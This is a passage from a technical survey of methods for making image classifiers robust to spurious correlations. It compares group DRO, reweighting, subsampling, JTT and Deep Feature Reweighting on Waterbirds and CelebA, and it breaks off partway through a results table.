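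where $\hat{L}_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training images and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test loss, many of which shrink at that rate as the number of images grows.

With $C = 2$, the term is $2/\sqrt{56} = 0.267$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} = 0.034$ for landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equally bad when the training loss for waterbirds on land is 0.233 lower. The term does not depend on $\theta$, so it affects which group receives the weight but not the gradient of each group's loss, and it cannot help once all the losses have reached zero.

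Adding the adjustment to the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On that dataset, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while $C = 4$ was too large and improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The CelebA groups are much larger, so $C = 2$ would give a term of just 0.054 even for the 1,387 blond men. Sagawa and colleagues also observe that the strong penalty had already made the gaps between training and test accuracy more similar across the CelebA groups.

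### Does the objective or the labels do the work?

Reweighting and subsampling also use group labels, and both are simpler than group DRO. Reweighting gives every group the same total influence, for example by drawing images from each group equally often. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images in Waterbirds and 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 in CelebA.

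In theory, group DRO can do better than any fixed weighting when the loss is not convex. If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting always yields the same classifier as group DRO, though finding it amounts to solving the group DRO problem. Sagawa and colleagues give a nonconvex example with two data points. The best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a setting that suits one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

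Group DRO had a modest advantage over reweighting in these experiments. After the penalty and stopping time were tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% for group DRO and 88.0% for reweighting. On CelebA it was 88.9% and 83.3%. The standard deviations from the size of the test groups were between 1.1 and 2.8 points. Group DRO also benefited from the size adjustment, which has no counterpart in reweighting.

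Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected the winner by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives the resulting test worst-group accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over the runs:

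| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Reweighting | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

The three methods that use group labels do not differ significantly on these two datasets. Even ERM comes close to them on Waterbirds, where its figure is far above the one Sagawa and colleagues published.

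Group DRO was clearly better on one dataset, MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never". Group DRO reached 78.0%, reweighting 69.6% and subsampling 68.9%. Only about 7% of the training sentences contain such a word, so most of the data is free of the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for a correlation this mild, because it discards or downweights much useful data, whereas group DRO shifts weight only as far as the losses require. If they are right, the adaptive objective matters most when the spurious correlation affects a small part of the data.

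In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group labels mattered more on the validation set than on the training set. When they selected settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 17.2 for reweighting, 10.4 for subsampling and 15.6 for ERM. Replacing ERM with group DRO gained 7.0 points, and replacing it with subsampling gained 5.3. A method that needs no group labels for training may therefore still depend on them for tuning.

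Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but they behave differently in a network that can fit every training image. When the comparison was restricted to weakly regularised models, reweighting lost 12 points and group DRO lost 10.3, but subsampling lost only 1.5. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain the difference for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, unregularised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Multiplying the loss of a waterbird on land by 62 does not move that point, so reweighted and ordinary training converge to the same classifier. Subsampling can change the classifier because it can discard some of the nearest points.

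That classifier tends to use the shortcut because, as in the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, doing so takes smaller weights. Here the difference comes from memorisation. Each image also has a large number of noise features, which the classifier can use to memorise it, and the core feature is a noisier guide to the label than the spurious feature is to the background. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority images, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ images. For positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$ and a typical squared length $\sigma^2$ of the noise vectors, the best spurious solution and every core solution satisfy

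$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The spurious solution therefore has smaller weights when $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$. Subsampling removes that advantage by making the minority groups half of the data. The theorem covers only extreme imbalance, with at most one minority image in 2,001, but simulations with 10% minority points showed the same pattern. Reweighted models had a worst-group error of 28.5% at the best small size and about 55% at very large sizes. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

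The same happened with photographs from CelebA, on which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-10, a smaller image network. With reweighting, the narrowest version reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy even though it could not fit all the training images, while versions wide enough to fit them fell below 40%. With subsampling, wider networks did better, and one reached 84.9% using 3.4% of the images. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, almost the same as the 88.7% of the narrow reweighted network. A few thousand balanced images were enough on these benchmarks, but discarding most of the data would presumably do harm where the core feature takes many images to learn.

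### When the group labels describe the wrong attribute

All these methods assume that the groups separate the images that follow the spurious correlation from those that break it. Alloula and colleagues tested what happens when the groups don't. They started from a chest X-ray classifier that performed better for one sex than the other. Resampling the training images by sex did not help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and electrocardiogram wires, which the classifier used as shortcuts and which were not equally common in men and women.

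To imitate this, they built four datasets with a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute such as sex. The spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other, or 87.5% overall. Grouping by sex and label fails because each of those four groups already contains a quarter of the images, so balancing them changes nothing. Group DRO could at most put all its weight on the sex with the weaker correlation, where the match is still 80%. Grouping by spurious attribute and label lets reweighting bring the overall match down to 50%.

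Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on these datasets with up to 15 different groupings. Some groupings gave considerably better results than ERM, which applies no correction, while others gave worse results. They link success to how closely a reweighting of the groups can reproduce the unbiased test distribution. An accuracy gap between two groups is therefore not enough reason to train on those groups, and training on different ones may close the gap best.

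An imperfect grouping can still work if it is closely related to the right one. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

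### Noisy and missing labels

Errors in the group labels do more damage than their frequency suggests, because the majority is so large. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse the case in which an annotator records the wrong background with probability $p$. If each of the two minority groups has a true share $\pi_0$ of the data, its share according to the annotations is

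$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\,\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\big).$$

With two equally large classes and proportions like those in Waterbirds, each minority group makes up a fraction $\pi_0 = 0.025$ of the data. At a label error rate of 5%, correctly labeled minority images and mislabeled majority images each contribute 0.02375 to the group labeled as a minority, for a total of 0.0475, so half of the images in that group belong to the majority. After subsampling by these labels, each true minority group makes up 12.6% of the data instead of the intended 25%. At an error rate of 10%, its share is 8.2%.

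Stromberg and colleagues prove that subsampling and reweighting lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as the fraction $p$ of wrong group labels grows, until at $p = 0.5$ both do no better than ERM. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear classifier on fixed features, and groups with distributions of the same shape. Their own method infers which images belong to minority groups, and on several public datasets it outperformed methods that relied on group labels once 5% of the labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, according to a study they cite in which people mislabeled image classes up to 40% of the time.

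More often there are no group labels at all for most images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) counts this as a practical drawback of group DRO, which needs labels for every training and validation image, often at the price of manual annotation. The obvious economy is to label some of the images and train on those alone. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, tried this with about 10% of the labels, which left 508 labelled images in Waterbirds, only five of them from the smallest group. Accuracy on the minority group, in per cent, was as follows:

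| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, all images labelled | 83 | 80 |
| Group DRO on the labelled 10% only | 44 | 40 |
| ERM on all images | 60 | 45 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 49 |

Group DRO on the labelled images alone did worse than ERM, which used no group labels but ten times as many images. Lokhande and colleagues propose Worst-off DRO, which also trains on the unlabelled images. It assigns them to groups in the way that makes the weighted loss largest, while keeping each group's share close to its share of the labelled images. If the true assignment is among those allowed, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the true group DRO loss, so reducing it limits the true loss. This requires that labels are missing completely at random, which is false if, for example, people in one group are more likely to withhold the information. The gain over ERM was small, and on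 Waterbirds a method without any group labels reached the same 65%.

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and Ballas, 2022) trains a model on the group-labelled images to predict the missing group labels, then runs robust optimisation with the predictions. It outperformed methods that use no group labels when between 1% and 33% of the data had them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to decide how much weight each of the other images receives. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers assigned wrong class labels to up to 40% of those other images, because the method reduced the weight of mislabelled minority images almost to zero. The researchers recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small group-labelled set.

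## Can minority images be found without group labels on the training set?

A network that relies on the background tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its mistakes on the training set are a rough guide to which images break the correlation. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Just Train Twice*, or JTT for short. The training images need class labels but no group labels, and the method has two stages:

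1. Train an identification network $\hat{f}_{\text{id}}$ by ERM for $T$ passes through the data, then collect the training images it misclassifies. They form the error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
2. Train a new network by ERM on a dataset in which every image in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other image once.

The new network therefore minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x, y)) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x, y)),$$

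which, apart from a constant factor, is the ERM objective again if $\lambda = 1$.

Stage 1 has to end before the network fits every training image, because the error set would then be empty. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues eventually did fit every image. Liu and colleagues got their best validation results on Waterbirds with $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$. Sixty passes is a lot for early stopping, but they also used a low learning rate and the strong $\ell_2$ penalty of 1.0 from the group DRO experiments. When they varied $T$ between 20 and 100, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 and lower outside that range. On CelebA, a single pass and $\lambda = 50$ worked best.

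### What the error set contains

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how many minority images to expect among the errors. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images whose background matches the label. Suppose that the identification network's output agrees with the background on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the images in each group. It then misclassifies a share $\varepsilon$ of the majority images and $1 - \varepsilon$ of the minority images, so by Bayes' rule

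$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this share is 72%, compared with 5% in the whole training set. If the correlation is complete ($\rho = 1$), the share is zero and JTT has no minority images to repeat.

The actual error set on Waterbirds was less pure. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), and these made up 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 images. The other counts below follow from Liu and colleagues' figures for how over-represented each group was. The last column uses the tuned value, $\lambda = 100$.

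| Group | Training images | Over-representation among the errors | Approximate number in the error set | Share of the data before repetition | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 times | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 times | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 times | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 times | 4 | 72.9% | 13% |

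For waterbirds on land, 49 images appear 100 times and the other 7 once, which makes 4,907 of about 30,300 images, or 16%.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating these images helps. In the original training set, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the images with a land background and 85% of those with a water background. After the repetition, these shares are about 56% and 67%, so the background gives little information about the label.

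The final network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. Across these and two text datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. On Waterbirds, however, the worst-group accuracy of Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ERM was within about a percentage point of JTT's.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the particular images in the Waterbirds error set matter by replacing each one with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set reduced it further, to 80.7%. The counts in the table suggest that this is because, without those repetitions, waterbirds would make up only 13% of the images with a water background, so a water background would predict landbirds.

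The swap works only if it preserves the number of images from each of the four groups. When Liu and colleagues preserved only the total numbers of majority and minority images, both average and worst-group accuracy were low. Almost all the majority images in the error set are waterbirds, but 77% of majority images overall are landbirds on land, so this swap undoes most of the correction for class imbalance.

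Knowing exactly which images are in the minority doesn't guarantee a better result. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to repeat all minority images and no others, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. Most of the repeated CelebA images show non-blond women, whom ERM already classified correctly 95.1% of the time, so the repetition helps little with blond men. JTT's error set contained hardly any non-blond women, and about three-quarters of it was blond women, who belong to the rarer class.

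### Why not update the errors during training?

Two earlier methods also give more weight to difficult images, but they recompute the weights as training proceeds. CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk, minimises the average loss on the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the training images:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

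The maximum puts all the weight on the $\alpha n$ images with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss of these images is at least as high as that of any group, so reducing it limits the loss of the worst group, even if nobody has identified that group. However, these images may come from several groups.

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two networks at the same time. The aim is to make one of them as biased as possible. If $p$ is the probability that this network assigns to the correct class, its loss is $(1 - p^k)/k$ for a constant $k$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^k$ times the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$. With $k = 0.5$, the setting Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, an image with $p = 0.9$ has three times the factor of an image with $p = 0.1$. The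 biased network therefore concentrates on images it already finds easy. The other network learns with the usual loss, and each image has the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the usual losses of the biased and the other network. For example, suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water, while the other network gives 0.5 and 0.7. The weights are then 0.77 and 0.13.

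Liu and colleagues compared the methods after tuning each on a validation set with group labels. The table gives test accuracies in per cent; the group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 97.3 | 47.2 | 95.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 82.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
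| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The images that CVaR DRO selected on Waterbirds changed considerably during training. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of them, compared with a constant 19% of JTT's error set, and at some points only 20% of the waterbirds on land had extra weight. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the selection than of JTT's error set, but the selection was much smaller and included only 13% of the blond men. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause of the instability. It may come from a feedback loop in which extra weight reduces an image's loss, the image drops out of the selection, and the network returns to the background rule until the loss is high again.

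*Just Train Twice* also tests a version of JTT that replaces the error set with the current network's errors every $K$ passes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% for $K = 10$, 72.1% for $K = 20$, 86.8% for $K = 30$ and 88.6% for $K = 50$. Frequent updates do harm, but these figures do not support the paper's stronger claim that keeping the set fixed is critical. Updating it every 50 passes gave slightly higher accuracy than never updating it, although that difference could be chance, since the test set has 642 waterbirds on land.

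### When the error is in the label

A network's prediction also differs from the label when the label is wrong. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 480 images would be mislabelled, twice the number of minority images. A classifier that uses only the background would then have an error set of about 670 images, of which only 216 would be correctly labelled minority images. The other 456 would all have wrong labels, and JTT would repeat each of them 100 times.

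In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong labels affect AFR, a related method that weights images by their loss and retrains only the last layer. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.3% to 58.7%. Group DRO, which also responds to high losses, fell from 90.6% to 72.9%.

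POTER compares training images with validation images from the minority groups, without using the errors. Within each class, it finds the way to move the feature vectors of the training images onto those of the minority validation images that minimizes the total squared distance. Each training image $i$ gets a number $f_i$, which measures how much this total would rise if the image had more weight. The image's weight in training is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets a low weight because its features are far from those of real waterbirds on land.

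POTER reached 90.9% on Waterbirds with the original labels, 89.4% with 10% label noise and 85.3% with 30%. It still reached 78.3% when Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in only the two minority groups. But POTER relies more directly on validation group labels than JTT does, because it uses them to compute the training weights. The validation images must also have correct class labels and represent all the groups that matter.

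### How much JTT depends on validation group labels

JTT trains without group labels but uses them to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate, the penalty and the stopping time. When Liu and colleagues chose these by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below ERM's, though ERM was tuned for worst-group accuracy. CVaR DRO fell to 62.0% and 36.1%, and Learning from Failure to 44.1% and 24.4%. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit the minority images individually.

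The validation set can be small, however. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with a fraction of each validation set and obtained these worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The caption in *Just Train Twice* says the drop at one twentieth of the validation set is on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. A drop is also more likely on Waterbirds, because a twentieth of its validation set is about 60 images, including about seven waterbirds on land. One more mistake on those seven changes the group's estimated accuracy by about 14 points. A twentieth of the CelebA set still has 993 images. About 120 group labels, a tenth of the validation set, were therefore enough on Waterbirds, compared with the 4,795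 that group DRO uses for training. Someone still has to know which attribute is spurious to provide those labels.

Newer work often keeps this dependence. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) follows JTT in using a network trained for one pass on CelebA to infer the spurious attribute. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to choose which version of the network to keep for every method it tests, including those designed to work without them.

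Published comparisons can obscure a method's dependence on validation group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists Learning from Failure among the methods that use no group labels, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% and 77.2%. However, Liu and colleagues obtained these figures by tuning on validation groups. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) correctly lists the same figures under methods that use validation group labels.

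### What replaces the validation labels

A method with no group labels at all needs another way to choose its settings. Some methods infer groups and use them for both training and validation. GEORGE clusters the feature vectors of an ERM network, runs group DRO on the clusters and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. Other methods compare accuracy between classes, since class labels are available anyway. BAM deliberately exaggerates the bias of its identification network, gives more weight to the images that network misclassifies and selects the final network with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes.

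The worst-group test accuracies below are percentages. Garg and colleagues report the figures for GEORGE and their own method, NCT, and Ye and colleagues report those for BAM and their own method, Evidential Alignment.

| Method | What replaces worst-group validation accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Accuracy on the worst cluster | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| BAM | Difference in accuracy between classes | 89.1 | 80.1 |
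| Evidential Alignment | Accuracy on the worst class | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| NCT | Accuracy on the worst inferred group | 88.0 | 86.1 |

How well class accuracy works as a substitute depends on the validation set. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on the background loses accuracy on both classes. CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Only 182 of its 3,056 blond people are men, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still be right on 94% of the class.

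Evidential Alignment gains from this balance in another way, because it retrains the last layer on half of the validation images. It draws the two classes equally often, which on Waterbirds makes all four groups about equally common without group labels. The weights it gives to images are unlikely to explain the result. In the formula, a misclassified image has a weight of at most 1, the same as every correctly classified image, although Ye and colleagues describe the weights as favouring misclassified images about which the network is uncertain. When they used a tenth of the validation set instead of half, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 83.0%. The Waterbirds figure is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when all the available images have the same skew.

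Neural classification trees (NCT) build JTT's split between errors and non-errors into the network. After a brief first round of training, the method divides each class into an "easy" part, which the network classified correctly, and a "hard" part, which it misclassified. The network then learns to distinguish the four parts of Waterbirds, and a new image gets the class of the part with the highest score. The hard parts captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. For validation, Garg and colleagues group the images by the part the network assigns them to and use the lowest class accuracy among the parts.

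Over the course of training, the substitute's rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, so it usually identified the better of two versions. It was a poor estimate of the accuracy itself, averaging 70.2% on CelebA for networks that scored 86.1% on the true worst test group. On a digit task in which the digit 8 was rare, the rank correlation was only 0.43. ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% there, so many of the rare images were never misclassified.

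Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing a stopping time for the identification stage. He trains an ERM network to convergence, blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network recognises most images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but has memorised the exceptions using details that blurring removes. The prediction changed for about 70% of the images in each Waterbirds minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction changed and sampled the four resulting sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. He ran the experiment once, on one dataset, and did not test other strengths of blur. The water and forest scenes in Waterbirds remain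 recognisable when blurred, but the test might fail if the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small token on an X-ray.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that uses no group labels. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and corrects the output only when the network classifies an image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. These gains are much smaller than those from methods that retrain the network.

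Inferred group labels can also be a poor basis for choosing a model. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used SpRAy, which clusters maps of the pixels behind each prediction, to infer group labels for the validation set. On the Follicles dataset, validation accuracy computed with these labels had no meaningful relationship with test accuracy, and selecting a model by it was about as good as choosing at random. With the true group labels, the relationship was weak, but the model with the best validation result was also the best on the test set. The researchers suggest that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one the test measured.

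## Does an ordinarily trained network already contain the core features?

An image classifier's feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers called features. To score a class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network can therefore misclassify a waterbird on land for two reasons. Its features may carry too little information about the bird, or they may carry enough while the last layer gives the background too much weight. Group DRO and JTT retrain the whole network, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right. If the problem is only in the last layer's weights, replacing that layer should be enough, which takes minutes.

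### Waterbirds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained one more network only on birds against a uniform grey background. They then tested every network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

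| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When bird and background were completely correlated in training, no image gave the network a reason to rely on the bird rather than the background, and it scored 38.4% on ordinary images. The same network scored 94.0% on grey backgrounds, only 1.5 points below the network trained on grey backgrounds. Naming the background instead of the bird, also under complete correlation, gave similar scores of 36.1% with the birds present and 92.7% without them.

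For most images, the network's score was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore appears to process the two almost separately and add the resulting scores in the last layer, where a strong background score can outweigh the bird's.

However, all these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, before they saw Waterbirds. They may have brought their knowledge of birds with them. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by fitting a new last layer, with the method described below, to extractors with different training histories. The worst-group accuracies in per cent were as follows:

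| What the extractor trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, an extractor trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds did far better than one trained only on Waterbirds. Most of the information about birds evidently comes from ImageNet, since the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are too few to learn good features from scratch. The 94.0% result on grey backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that a network learns about birds when the background already predicts every label. CelebA has 162,770 training images, so its results better support the idea that ordinary training produces core features.

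### Reading the core feature out of Dominoes networks

The Dominoes experiments avoid the problem of pretraining because Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks from random weights on all three variants. In each variant, the upper digit is the spurious attribute and the lower picture is the core feature.

Blacking out the upper digit may not stop a network from using the upper half of the image, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and the network may treat an empty half as a 1. The researchers therefore also tested whether the core feature could be decoded from the network's features. They froze the network, ran a group-balanced set of images through its feature extractor, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label from the features. If this classifier does well on new images from all four groups, the features contain the core feature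 in a form that a last layer could use.

In all three variants, when the upper digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of images, decoding came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the lower pictures alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, decoding still recovered the lower picture well if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, even though the networks themselves scored 0% on the worst group. Decoding did not work well if the lower picture was a car or a truck, which was the hardest of the three to learn.

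Successful decoding does not prove that training taught the network the core feature, because strokes and edges that distinguish a 0 from a 1 may also help to distinguish a 7 from a 9. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone and then decoded the lower pictures from their features. The control networks reached an accuracy of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The original networks beat the control on every variant when the correlation was 95% or 99%. When the correlation was complete, they clearly beat the control only for digits, with an accuracy of about 99%, and at best matched it for clothing and vehicles. The clothing result shows that general-purpose features are enough to tell a coat from a dress, but it gives no evidence that the network learned to do so from completely correlated data.

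The same caution applies to ColorMNIST. When colour predicted every training label, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. The experiment had no control network trained on colour alone, so it is unclear how much of the 77.3% comes from learning about digits.

These findings are compatible with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues observed on similar images, because Shah and colleagues measured which features the network's output used, not which features were available.

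### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a training method, Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training images, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the feature extractor $e$ fixed. Compute the features of a separate set of images that have group labels, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
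3. Draw a balanced subset $B_k$ by keeping every image of the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ to this subset:

$$(w^{(k)}, b^{(k)}) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i \in B_k} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot e(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and use the average of the ten sets of weights.

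The $\ell_1$ penalty $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. The Waterbirds refit has about 500 images for 2,048 features, so an unpenalised classifier can fit the images with features unrelated to birds. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several fits helps more on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. The researchers fitted the last layer on half of the validation set, chose $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

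An example with two features shows how changing only the weights can repair a classifier. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that the extractor outputs a bird feature $z_c$ and a background feature $z_s$, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird feature is right for 90% of the images in every group, and the background feature always shows the true background. For two such features, logistic regression gives each the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of images in which the feature agrees with the label. If the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, the score is

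$$2.20\,z_c + 2.94\,z_s.$$

A waterbird on land gets a score of about −0.7 even when the bird feature is right, so the classifier outputs "landbird". It misclassifies every minority image but is right on 95% of the training distribution. In a group-balanced set, the background agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is $\ln 1 = 0$. The score becomes $2.20\,z_c$, which is right for 90% of the images in each group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy on the training distribution falls from 95% to 90%.

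The repair would fail if the extractor mixed the two features. If the bird feature $z_c$ is always right but the extractor outputs only $m = z_c + 2z_s$, where $z_s$ is the background feature, then $m$ is 3 for waterbirds on water, 1 for landbirds on water, −1 for waterbirds on land and −3 for landbirds on land. The value of $m$ determines the bird, but the two classes alternate along the line, so every threshold misclassifies at least one whole group. DFR therefore needs core features in a form that a linear classifier can use. It also needs a set of images in which the minority groups are present and labelled.

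### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for ERM and three versions of DFR, which differ in the images used for each stage.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
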